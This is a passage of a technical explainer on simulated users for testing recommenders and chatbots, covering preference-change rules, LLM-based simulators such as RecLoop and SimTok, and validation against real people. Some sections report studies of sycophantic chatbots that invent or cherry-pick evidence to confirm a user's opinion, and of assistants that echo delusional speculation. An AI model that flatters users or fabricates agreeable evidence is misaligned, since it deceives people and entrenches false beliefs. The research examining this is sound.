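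Preference change is optional in T-RECS. A developer can run a simulation with fixed tastes, then run it again with a transition rule. Any narrowing in the first run comes from the recommender's lists and the choice model, and the difference between the runs comes from the users' changing tastes.

T-RECS can also simulate content creators, who add new items during the run and can change what they make in response to the audience. If folk gets the most clicks, musicians who used to record jazz may start recording folk. A jazz fan would then see less variety even if her tastes and the recommender's policy stayed the same. Lucherini and colleagues added such creators to their replication to study whether new items become more alike. Most simulations leave creators out, so they would miss this effect.

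A step in T-RECS has no fixed length, because the program skips any period in which nobody interacts with the system. If a rule moves a user's tastes by 10% per step, someone has to decide whether a step represents one song or one month.

### Three rules from psychology

RecSim and T-RECS let developers write whatever transition rule they like. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) recommends starting from an effect that psychologists have measured, turning it into an equation, and checking whether simulated users behave plausibly. The paper does this for three effects. In its equations, pₜ is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences at step t, vₜ describes the item she sees, and γ is a rate between 0 and 1. She rates an item higher the more closely vₜ lines up with pₜ.

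Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(vₜ − pₜ)

so her preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the service shows, even if she dislikes it. A review covers about 200 studies of the effect, but many of them used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't read Japanese. In an experiment closer to a recommender, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

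Curmei and colleagues ran each rule with a greedy recommender, which always shows the item it expects the user to rate highest. Under mere exposure, the user's preferences move towards that item, so it remains the best match and the recommender shows it again. The user's preferences end up matching that one item. With a random recommender, the preferences move around the middle of the catalogue instead.

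Operant conditioning means doing more of what has been rewarding and less of what has been unpleasant. Curmei and colleagues use surprise as the reward:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ|sₜ|(sgn(sₜ)vₜ − pₜ)

sₜ = arctan(rₜ − bₜ)

Here rₜ is her rating of the item and bₜ is an average of her past ratings, usually weighted towards recent ones. The function sgn is 1 if the surprise is positive and −1 if it is negative. An item that beats her expectations draws her preferences towards it, and a disappointing one pushes them away. This rule also has a sign problem in print, because the paper's formula has bₜ − rₜ, which would make pleasant surprises push the user away. The explanation and the simulation results both fit rₜ − bₜ.

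The evidence for this rule is further removed from recommenders. It includes B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which rats learned to press a button for food, and a study in which shipping costs, delivery times and prices influenced which of two online shops people chose. These studies measured behavior, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that applying the results to preferences requires an extra assumption.

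With a greedy recommender, operant conditioning produces cycles. The user enjoys an item more than she expected, likes it more, and the recommender shows it again. Her expectations then catch up with her enjoyment. A slightly disappointing experience lowers her interest, which makes the next one more disappointing. The recommender keeps showing the same thing until she has lost almost all interest. Later, by chance, another kind of item surprises her and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycles in the psychological literature and say the rule may need changing.

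Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to its usual level after a change. The rule is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + γ(p* − pₜ)

where p* is a fixed baseline. The item doesn't appear in the equation, so the user returns to her baseline under a greedy recommender and under any other. When Curmei and colleagues combined this rule with one of the others, it held preferences closer to the baseline without stopping the wandering or the cycles.

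They support it with a study of lottery winners and people with paraplegia, and with several short experiments. People's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These experiments don't fit the rule very well. If someone likes a painting less after seeing it three times in a row, that suggests repetition reduces enjoyment, but the equation would produce the same change whatever she had been looking at.

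The studies also found opposite effects of repeated exposure. Pictures of products became more attractive, but paintings became less enjoyable. Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their rules will fit data from real recommenders, and none of the rules distinguishes seeing an item from choosing it. The psychology helps rule out some equations, such as those in which interest in a topic grows without limit, but it doesn't establish whether listening to folk music for a year will make someone like it more.

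### One listener under three rules

A small example shows how much the result depends on the rule. A listener's preference is 60% for topic A and 40% for topic B, an entropy of 0.673 nats. The service shows her only topic A, and the rate of change is 0.1 per step.

Under mere exposure, A's share rises by a tenth of its distance from 100% at each step, so after n steps it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ. Under adaptation with her starting point as the baseline, A's share stays at 60%. Under a wearing-out rule, A loses a tenth of its current share to B at each step, so after n steps A's share is 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

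| Rule | A's share after 2 steps | Entropy after 2 steps | A's share after 10 steps | Entropy after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.68 | 0.630 | 0.86 | 0.404 |
| Adaptation to the starting point | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| Wearing out | 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.21 | 0.513 |

The service behaves the same way in every row. Under the mere exposure rule, it steadily narrows the simulated user's preferences. Under the adaptation rule, it cannot affect them, because that rule ignores what the service shows. A developer who tested only with the adaptation rule would find no narrowing of preferences in any system.

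Under the wearing-out rule, the result depends on when the developer stops. After two steps her preferences are split almost evenly between the two topics, so entropy is close to its maximum. From the fourth step onwards, entropy is below its starting value. After ten steps she has narrowed considerably, but towards B, which the service never showed her, and the developer can see that change of direction only in the shares.

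Wearing-out rules also appear in published simulators. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) describes environments in which a user's ratings for a topic drop by a fixed amount if she has seen it too often recently. The drop ends once the topic has been absent for long enough, so it represents boredom rather than a lasting change of taste. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (2018) has one rule for topics that users tire of and another for topics they grow fonder of. This is more realistic than treating all topics alike, but it requires deciding which rule applies to each topic.

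The rate matters too. If the people in the product experiment began at 4 on the seven-point scale, an increase of 0.2 is about 7% of the distance to the top, and an increase of 0.03 is 1%. With those rates in place of 0.1, mere exposure would leave the listener's entropy after ten steps at 0.49 and 0.65 respectively. The conversion is very rough, but it shows that a detail of how people saw the pictures could determine whether the listener's preferences narrow substantially or hardly at all. Developers can also try to learn the rate, or the whole rule, from logs of past behaviour.

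Real tastes probably follow a mixture of rules. If mere exposure and adaptation both apply to the listener at a rate of 0.1, A's share levels off at 80%, where the pulls of the feed and her original taste cancel out.

### Users who learn what they like

A person's choices may narrow even if her tastes never change. The users simulated by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar have fixed tastes but don't know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. After trying one, they infer how much they would enjoy similar items.

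One way to write this is to arrange the items in a line or circle and let ρ, a number between 0 and 1, be the correlation between a user's enjoyment of neighbouring items. Items d places apart then have a correlation of ρ raised to the power d. If her beliefs follow a normal distribution and her first item gives her enjoyment x when she expected m, Bayes' rule changes what she expects from an item d places away by

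ρᵈ(x − m)

Suppose ρ is 0.8 and a listener initially expects her enjoyment of every album to be 5 out of 10. She tries a folk album and her enjoyment is 8. She now expects 7.4 from the album next to it, 6.0 from one five places away and 5.0 from one 20 places away, so she stays close to the first. If her enjoyment had been only 2, she would expect 2.6 from the neighbouring album and would do better to choose one far away. The same rule narrows her choices after a good first experience and broadens them after a bad one.

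Her uncertainty changes as well. The first album reduces the variance of her estimate for the album next to it by 64%, but barely changes it for an album 20 places away. If she dislikes risk, this gives her another reason to stay near what she knows. In this model, a recommender can broaden what people choose by telling them about distant items they would enjoy.

The entropy of this listener's true preferences would not change, however narrow her choices became, so the measure should use her expectations instead. The remedy also differs from the one for mere exposure. Better information about jazz would help someone who wrongly expects to dislike it, but it might do little for someone whose taste for jazz has faded.

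### Users who talk to an agreeable chatbot

Bayes' rule can also describe how a user revises an opinion in conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a user who starts out giving a 50% chance to each of two claims, such as that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous. The first claim is true. Each round has four steps:

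1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim with a probability equal to her belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each one has a 60% chance of favouring the true claim.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With a probability that the developer sets, it is sycophantic and gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she stated, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise, it picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it truthfully.
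4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds on the false claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To reach 99% confidence in the claim, she needs to hear 12 more reports for it than against it. An early run of reports supporting the claim makes her more likely to state it again, which leads the chatbot to supply more support for it.

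Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Very few users reached 99% confidence in the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. The increase was statistically significant even when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% of rounds. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less damage at every level. Restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true evidence also helped, but the chatbot could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention.

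A mere-exposure rule narrows a user whenever her feed is narrow, but Bayes' rule does not. Batista and Griffiths show that a Bayesian user converges on the truth if the chatbot ignores her guess when choosing examples and the truth is among the possibilities she considers. A developer therefore has better grounds for blaming the chatbot when a Bayesian user becomes entrenched in a false belief than when a mere-exposure user narrows.

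The result still depends on how far the user is assumed to trust the chatbot. In another set of runs, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was. Far fewer users then became confident in the false claim. Those who did were mostly talking to moderately sycophantic chatbots, because users soon stopped trusting one that agreed with nearly everything. When the chatbot could use only true evidence, suspicious users found its bias harder to detect and were more likely to end up misled than when it could invent evidence. A developer should therefore test with both trusting and suspicious users, at several levels of sycophancy.

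A stubborn person may resist a sycophantic chatbot better than the ideal user, which Chandra and colleagues regard as the upper limit. Someone who gave each report half its proper weight would need a surplus of 23 reports instead of 12 to become 99% confident in the false claim, and would probably get there less often in 100 rounds. Such a person would also learn more slowly from good evidence.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) includes stubbornness in the rule itself. If b is the user's current belief, e is where the latest message points, and b₀ is where she started, her new belief is

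b + η(e − b) + κ(b₀ − b)

where η is her susceptibility to evidence and κ is the strength of the pull back to her starting belief. This is the mixture of mere exposure and adaptation again, applied to a belief. Suppose she starts at 50%, every message points to 100%, and η stays at 0.1. Without the pull, her belief approaches 100%. If κ is 0.05, it levels off at 83%. In the paper's simulations of groups, biased messages moved agents with such a pull much less than agents without one. By setting κ high enough, a developer could make almost any chatbot look safe.

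People's opinions also depend on one another, so an argument about vaccine safety may change what someone thinks of drug companies. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) represents this with a Bayesian network, which links related beliefs so that a change in one spreads to the others. The paper uses 27 of these networks, with an average of 3.45 beliefs each. A language model breaks each incoming message into claims, the network updates the beliefs those claims affect, and the language model writes the simulated person's reply. A developer can inspect and alter the rule for how the simulated person's beliefs change, but the changes still depend on which claims the language model finds in each message.

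## Building simulated users from language models

Developers can also use a language model to simulate the whole user. They give the model a description of a person and some items, ask what that person would pick, and include the answers in later prompts. Feng and colleagues trace this approach in recommendation to a 2023 simulator called RecAgent. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed papers on recommenders that involve language-model agents. The share of these papers that used the agents as simulated users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

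A simulated user built from a language model can read a product description or argue with a chatbot, and nobody has to write an equation for how its preferences change. However, this makes it much harder to find out what rule those changes follow.

### The parts of a simulated user

RecLoop, the simulator that Yang and colleagues built for their study of generative recommenders, has most of the usual parts. Its users shop for office products or toys, and it works as follows:

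1. Before the run, a language model reads a real Amazon customer's purchases, ratings and reviews, and writes a first-person profile of 200 to 300 words. This base profile ranks her interests as high, medium or low and describes her habits and motives.
2. In each cycle, the recommender shows the user five items. One prompt gives the language model her current profile, her recent choices with the reasons for them, and descriptions of the five items. The model picks one item or none, and gives a reason.
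3. The simulator adds the choice to her short-term memory, which covers the last five cycles, and to her long-term memory, which keeps everything.
4. Every five cycles, the model reads the long-term memory and summarises her preferences, what drives her decisions and any trends. The simulator uses the summary to update her profile but keeps the base profile as an anchor. This step is called reflection.
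5. The recommender retrains on everyone's choices, and the next cycle begins.

One of the published profiles describes a toy buyer who likes cooperative board games most, followed by educational games and family games. It reads like a description of a person because the model was prompted to infer motives instead of listing purchases. But customers in the toy data had only 8.6 recorded purchases on average, and a purchase that fits no theme can easily drop out of such a short summary, so the simulated shopper may have narrower tastes than the real one before the recommender has shown her anything.

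*Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a different memory design. The short-term memory also tracks the simulated user's feelings, and the language model summarises this memory to form the long-term memory. A summary is shorter than a full record, but the simulated user can lose any details the model leaves out.

The prompt in step 2 does the work of a choice model. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, describe it as a probability for each item aᵢ, given the user's memory M and the list L that she sees:

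P(aᵢ | M, L)

Wei and colleagues label the items with letters so that the model can answer with a letter. A developer with access to the model's output probabilities, which add up to 1, can see how likely each letter was.

The simulated user's preferences exist only as prose, so there are no weights to put into the entropy formula. The developer can instead measure narrowing by showing her the same varied list at several points in the run, keeping her answers out of her memory, and calculating the entropy of the choice probabilities. If the probability that she chooses jazz falls from 30% in cycle 1 to 2% in cycle 15, her taste for jazz has weakened. Yang and colleagues measured only what the recommenders showed, so their results concern exposure.

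### Where the transition rule sits

RecSim specifies the transition rule in a line of code, while RecLoop has no explicit equation for it. The reflection prompt, the memory window and the language model's tendencies together determine how RecLoop's simulated users change.

The reflection prompt has the model identify which types of items the user consistently prefers or rejects. Suppose the folk listener's profile puts folk first and jazz second. The service shows her mostly folk, and over five cycles she picks four folk albums and one jazz album. The model may well write that she loves folk and leave out the jazz, and she will then choose accordingly. If the prompt had been about what she was getting tired of, the model could have turned the same five choices into a wish for something new. The prompt also requests insights to help serve the user better, which a business would want, but people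 don't usually think about their own tastes that way.

The short-term memory records an album only if the listener picks it, however often the service shows it to her, so this memory can't produce a mere-exposure effect. Its length also matters, because a choice could leave the memory before reflection covers it. In RecLoop, the memory window and the reflection interval are both five cycles, so this doesn't happen. If reflection took place every ten cycles instead, a user in cycle 8 would have no record of what she chose in cycle 2.

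RecLoop's choice prompt also makes simulated users' choices somewhat more stable. It includes instructions to "Make decisions that are consistent with your persona and previous interactions" and to select only items that truly fit the user's taste. Both discourage simulated users from trying anything unfamiliar, which may partly explain any narrowing they show.

The anchor works like the fixed baseline in hedonic adaptation, except that no numerical parameter sets its strength. A base profile in the prompt could strongly limit how far the simulated user's preferences change, or have almost no effect. The developer would have to run the simulation with and without the profile to find out.

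The language model's default behavior is the hardest part of a simulated user to inspect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and eventually return to their default behavior. Their tendency to agree may make the drift worse. A developer who sets up a stubborn user might, twenty messages later, be testing the assistant on an agreeable one. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that simulated beliefs also drift over repeated rounds, even when they start from real people's beliefs.

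Developers can add an explicit rule back in, such as a Bayesian network that tracks a simulated person's beliefs. *SimAI* (2026) similarly uses psychological network models to guide how simulated vulnerable users behave in long conversations with a chatbot.

### What RecLoop found

Yang and colleagues ran RecLoop with 4,905 users and 2,420 office products, and again with 19,412 users and 11,924 toys. The language model Qwen3-8B simulated every user at temperature 0, so it always gave its most probable answer. Each run lasted 15 cycles, so each user made at most 15 choices, and reflection took place at most three times, the last at the end of the run.

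They compared four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are conventional systems that score the items in the catalogue and recommend those with the highest scores. TIGER and OneRec are generative. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between users' lists in the final cycle.

| Recommender | Type | Office Products | Toys and Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores items | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Scores items | 0.138 | 0.037 |
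| TIGER | Generates items | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generates items | 0.064 | 0.057 |

On Office Products, these figures mean that two SASRec users typically shared nearly two of their five items, while two OneRec users shared less than one. The generative recommenders made users' items less alike.

On Toys and Games, OneRec finished with the highest overlap of the four. Its overlap started at about 0.048, jumped to 0.103 in cycle 4, and then fell most of the way back. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that generative recommenders can recover from early concentration. The result also means that the ranking depends on the catalogue and on when the run stops.

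Individual users' lists also narrowed. Category entropy ended below its starting level in nearly every case and fell fastest in the early cycles under SASRec and Mamba4Rec. The exception was again OneRec on toys, where entropy across the finest categories stayed above its starting level.

The Gini coefficient generally rose for all four recommenders in both catalogues. On toys, TIGER had the lowest overlap but also the highest Gini coefficient, 0.970. TIGER would get the same coefficient if it spread its recommendations evenly over 3% of the toys, or about 360, which is still enough for most pairs of users to get different lists.

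The codes inside the generative recommenders show where variety disappeared. On Office Products, the entropy of TIGER's coarsest codes fell by 53.6% and that of its finest by 13.4%. The ten most common coarse codes rose from 27.0% to 86.6% of its recommendations. By the end, TIGER was recommending far fewer kinds of products, though it still chose among similar products within those kinds.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist narrowing better. They compared OneRec models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for recommending toys, and the final entropy of the coarsest codes was 5.30 for the smallest model and 6.67 for the largest. Both figures are far above the maximum entropy for a list of five, so they must pool the recommendations for all users. The larger model therefore seems to use more of the catalogue, but each person doesn't necessarily see more variety.

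The biggest gap is that Yang and colleagues tested only one user model. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, and they didn't calibrate the simulated users against real behaviour on the same data. They warn readers not to take the effect sizes as estimates for real services, and present the results as controlled comparisons between recommenders. That framing is fair, but a different user model could also change the comparisons.

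They also did not include a random recommender or users with fixed profiles, so it is impossible to tell how much of the narrowing came from the simulated shoppers. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a control that would help. In its echo chamber simulation, 100 language-model agents never change their opinions, so any difference between runs must come from what they see and whom they interact with.

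### A short-video service with 20 users

A smaller simulation, *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a few lines of the profile can matter. It has 20 simulated users of a short-video service and over 4,000 real videos from a Chinese platform, sorted into 21 broad categories, 55 narrower ones and 232 very narrow ones. Each user has an invented profile that gives her age, gender, type of city, initial interests and the price of her phone, which stands in for income.

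In each round, every user read text descriptions of five videos, one at a time, and could watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike each one. The recommender, which used matrix factorisation in the main experiments, then learned from these reactions, weighting some more than others.

Sukiennik and colleagues tried two versions of the users. In one, each user had a reason for being on the service, such as entertainment, escapism or looking for variety. In the other, each user had random scores on five personality traits. In both versions, the entropy of the videos watched fell sharply in the first few rounds. It then partly recovered among users with a reason but stayed low among users with personality scores.

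They conclude that personality encourages filter bubbles. A more cautious reading is that the same kind of recommender looked worse when the prompt described its users differently. This may partly be because some users in the first version could be instructed to look for variety, and such users will tend to find some.

The paper names several other influences on narrowing:

- Younger users watched a narrower range than older ones, and phone price also made a difference. The paper itself calls these differences small, and 20 invented people can't reveal much about age groups.
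- The share of first-round videos that matched users' stated interests affected later variety, but in no clear order. Matching all of them gave the most variety by the end, yet matching none or a quarter also did better than the default of half.
- Variety rose, and satisfaction stayed high, when the recommender gave comments and saves much more weight than passive viewing and counted skips against a video. When passive viewing counted for more than likes and comments, satisfaction was highest and variety lowest.

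With so few users, some of these patterns could easily be chance. One measure is also unsuitable for detecting narrowing. It counts a user as in a filter bubble if she has seen fewer categories than the median user. At most half the users can meet that definition, and the number who do wouldn't change if everyone lost half of their categories.

One simulated user started out interested in history and watched a video about Soviet leaders. He then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. Sukiennik and colleagues say, perhaps rightly, that this matches what people may experience on a real platform. But a single video was enough to narrow his interests, and developers can't slow the narrowing by lowering a rate of change, as they can with γ in the psychological rules.

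### Long conversations with an assistant

Simulated users can also talk to a chatbot for many turns while the developer tracks what they write or believe. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) generated 3,500 conversations of 34 turns each to see whether assistants amplify delusional language. They started with 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in communities about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal. They matched these users on activity and language with a comparison group from communities about topics such as cooking and engineering.

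GPT-5-nano simulated each person using five of their posts and was asked to reply in the same style, in one to three sentences. The assistants were GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In a further set of conversations, the assistant also received the score of the user's latest message. The table shows the average change in score per turn.

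| Assistant | Users from delusion-related communities | Comparison users | Delusion-related users, assistant sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

The score rises by 0.021 per turn, or about 0.2 in ten turns. The trends had the same direction in conversations of 20, 34 and 50 turns and at three temperatures. The increase was largest when users doubted that the world was real. Assistants often joined in the speculation, with phrases such as "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories".

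The score measures language, which is only a rough guide to belief. The simulated user consists of five posts and the conversation so far, with no separately stored belief, and GPT-5-nano determines how the user changes by responding to that text. If the simulated user and the assistant each elaborate on the other's last message, the score can climb even though a real person might have got bored or changed the subject. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may reinforce each other in this way, and they describe the conversations as stress tests.

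The assistant's behaviour does affect simulated users, at least those played by GPT-5-nano. In the last column, the same kind of user talked to an assistant that behaved differently, and the trend reversed. The comparison group alone doesn't establish this, because its users started from different posts.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when an AI learns from its users' beliefs and repeats them back. They began with a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. People mistake the AI's answer for independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. If

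(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group never settles on the truth. Otherwise, everyone eventually does. With 100 people, the threshold is reached when both weights are 0.1.

They then replaced the equations with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. In each round, another copy of the model read all the agents' opinions and sent back a combined statement, and the agents revised their views. GPT-4.1 rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents began in two camps on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. After 200 rounds, nearly all held similar views.

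This is homogenisation, which is unsurprising when everyone keeps hearing the same summary of the group's opinion. A developer can calculate which side of the threshold the group is on in the mathematical model, but not in the language-model version, where an instruction such as "high trust" replaces λ₂ and nobody knows what number it corresponds to.

The Bayesian-network study, *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compares user models directly. Six persuaders tried to change simulated users' minds on 27 topics in four-turn conversations. Five were leading language models, and the sixth was a program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false.

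The program was the second most persuasive of the six against users played by an ordinary language model, the most persuasive against language-model users whose prompt also described how their beliefs were connected, and the least persuasive against users whose beliefs changed through a Bayesian network. In one conversation about internet censorship, an ordinary language-model user moved by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 after hearing the bare assertion, but by only 0.003 after hearing GPT-5's arguments. A developer looking for the assistant least likely to sway people would pick a different one depending on the user model.

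### Settings to record and vary

Anyone who tests a system on simulated users like these should record at least five settings and the exact wording of every prompt, and check whether the result holds when the settings or wording change.

| Setting | Value in RecLoop | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Qwen3-8B | How readily the user agrees, changes or falls back on the model's defaults |
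| Memory length | Choices from the last five cycles | How long one choice affects later ones |
| Reflection interval | Five cycles | How often recent choices become lasting tastes |
| Anchor to the original profile | Base profile kept at every update | How strongly the user returns to her first tastes |
| Temperature | 0 | How often she picks something other than her most likely choice |

The effect of changing the language model varies between studies. When *SimRec* (2026) replaced Qwen3.6-Plus with Kimi-K2.6 as the simulated user, the recommender ranked the right item first 1.66 percentage points less often but included slightly more of the right items in its top 100. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) found only modest differences between three small models in how human the simulated users seemed, but two models could seem equally human and still narrow at different speeds.

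*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) simulates an echo chamber with different language models. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5-4B lowered final polarisation from 2.99 to 2.61. It also lowered a second index, on which higher values mean a stronger echo chamber, from 0.41 to −0.11.

Giving simulated users more memory could make a system look either better or worse. In the same simulation, replacing an elaborate memory with a simple one reduced polarisation from 2.99 to 2.64, possibly because the elaborate version condensed repeated messages into a coherent belief. By contrast, *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) found that simulated people with longer memories of their own past statements were less prone to runaway polarisation, because those memories anchored them.

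Running the language model at temperature 0 is convenient because the same prompt should always produce the same choice, but it can cause narrowing by itself. Suppose the model gives a simulated listener a 60% chance of picking folk from a list and a 40% chance of picking jazz. At temperature 0 she picks folk every time, so the recommender is trained on data in which she never picks jazz. At temperature 1 she would pick jazz about four times in ten, but the developer would have to average over several runs because the results vary.

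Testing three values of each setting in every combination would take 243 runs. Changing one setting at a time takes 11 runs, or about 800,000 simulated choices for each recommender with RecLoop's office shoppers. That is practical with a small model, but it misses interactions between settings. For example, the anchor has no effect if reflection never takes place. At least two combinations are worth adding: a strong anchor with rare reflection, which will tend to make any recommender look harmless, and no anchor with frequent reflection, which will tend to make any recommender look harmful.

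## Checking simulated users against real people

A developer can vary a simulation's settings to see how much the result depends on them. Finding out which settings make simulated users behave like people requires comparing them with real users. The easiest comparisons use only existing logs, but developers can learn little about narrowing from them.

### Four checks, from easiest to hardest

The easiest check is whether simulated users make the same choices as the people they represent. The developer shows a simulated listener the same lists of albums that her real counterpart saw and counts how often both pick the same album.

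A slightly harder check is whether the simulated population has the right spread of tastes. If 15% of real listeners play almost nothing but folk, about 15% of the simulated ones should too. A simulator can pass this check and still get every individual wrong. For example, if half of a service's listeners love folk and the other half love jazz, a simulator could swap the two groups without changing the spread.

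A simulated user can also match more of a real person's individual choices by being less varied than that person. Suppose a listener picks folk 60% of the time and jazz 40%. A simulated user who always picks folk will match her choices 60% of the time, while one who picks at random in the same proportions as she does will match them only 52% of the time. A developer who selects simulators by accuracy alone will therefore prefer the one that always picks folk.

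Matching change over time is harder still. Simulated users should start where real people started and, under the same recommender, end up where those people were several months later. Logs contain only choices, so checking tastes or beliefs requires surveying or testing the same people repeatedly.

The hardest test for a simulator is predicting how people will respond to a policy that nobody has deployed. The developer records the prediction, gives the new policy to a random group of real users, and compares their responses with those of a group that keeps the old one.

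A claim that a new system will narrow people needs this hardest check, because it is a claim about the difference between an old policy and a new one. The simulator has to get that difference right. If it makes everyone 0.1 nats too narrow under both policies, the comparison is still correct. But the comparison is wrong if the simulator is accurate under the old policy and underestimates how quickly people respond to the new one.

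Checking the simulator against real users of the system under test exposes those people to the system, which the simulation was meant to avoid. A developer can instead build the simulator from data recorded before a past release, predict that release's effects, and compare the predictions with what happened. Accurate predictions over several releases are a reason to trust the simulator on the next one, as long as the next one isn't very different.

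### One step of belief change

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied single changes in individual people's beliefs. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their agreement with a statement on each of three topics, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Each person then read three comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 belief updates.

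A language model then played each person. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, answers to a short personality test, familiarity with the topic and real initial stance, followed by the same three comments. The table shows the results for six models. The error is the average distance between the simulated and real final stances. The bias is the average of the real final stance minus the simulated one, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

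| Model | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.12 |

Only Llama's bias was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. GPT-5-Mini's results show why a developer needs both columns. It had the smallest bias, so its group average was almost exactly right, but it was off by 0.82 points for the typical person on a scale four points wide.

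These errors would be easier to judge next to a simple baseline, such as a simulated user whose preferences never change. Its average error would equal the average distance that real people moved. Many of them didn't move at all, so this baseline could be hard to beat, and a developer who repeats the test should include it.

Pohl and colleagues also found that people often kept their initial stance, while the models changed theirs more often, usually by a single point. People who did change their stance tended to move further than the simulated ones. Most models also put too many people at the neutral position and too few at the extremes.

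The models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the simulated ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model. Real people disagreed with one another about the best comments, but each model tended to favour the same ones whichever person it was simulating.

The wording of the statement also affected some models' results. Half the participants saw a version in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. Real people's average stance fell by 0.43 points with one version and 0.36 with the other. With Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the most accurate model overall, the simulated users' average stance fell by 0.54 and 0.05 respectively. A developer who tested this model with only the second version would have concluded that the comments barely affected anyone.

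All of these results come from simulations that started from people's real stances. When the models had to guess the initial stances from the other information, they again produced too few extreme views, and all six then got the final stances significantly wrong. Demographic details and personality scores, which many simulators rely on, made no consistent difference, and three of the models did about as well without them.

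This is a serious problem for long simulations because, after the first round, the simulated user starts from a stance the model produced, and the models did badly from such stances. Pohl and colleagues therefore expect errors to compound from round to round, which they call simulation drift. Their experiment had only one round, so they did not measure this drift.

Stronger models released since then may be more accurate, because larger models within a family usually made smaller errors. But across families, neither size nor newness reliably predicted accuracy.

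### What these biases would do to a measure of belief narrowing

Pohl and colleagues did not measure narrowing, so the consequences for such a measure are a matter of inference.

Frequent small shifts would make simulated users look more open-minded than real people. Suppose ten people read a good argument against their view. Two move by two points and the rest don't move. Among their ten simulated counterparts, four move by one point. The average shift is 0.4 in both groups, but a developer counting the users willing to reconsider would find four in the simulated group and only two among the real people.

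The pull towards neutral could distort the result in either direction, depending on the comparison. Suppose a woman's stance is 1.5 and would stay there with or without a personalised assistant, but the language model playing her drifts a tenth of the remaining distance towards neutral each round. With the assistant's memory off, her simulated stance falls to 0.52 after ten rounds. With the memory on, the assistant keeps repeating her original view, which moves the simulated stance a tenth of the way back towards 1.5 each round, and it ends at 0.83.

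A developer who looked only at the run with memory would see the user become more moderate and find no entrenchment. Comparing the two runs would lead the developer to conclude that memory had kept the user 0.31 points more extreme, although its true effect is zero.

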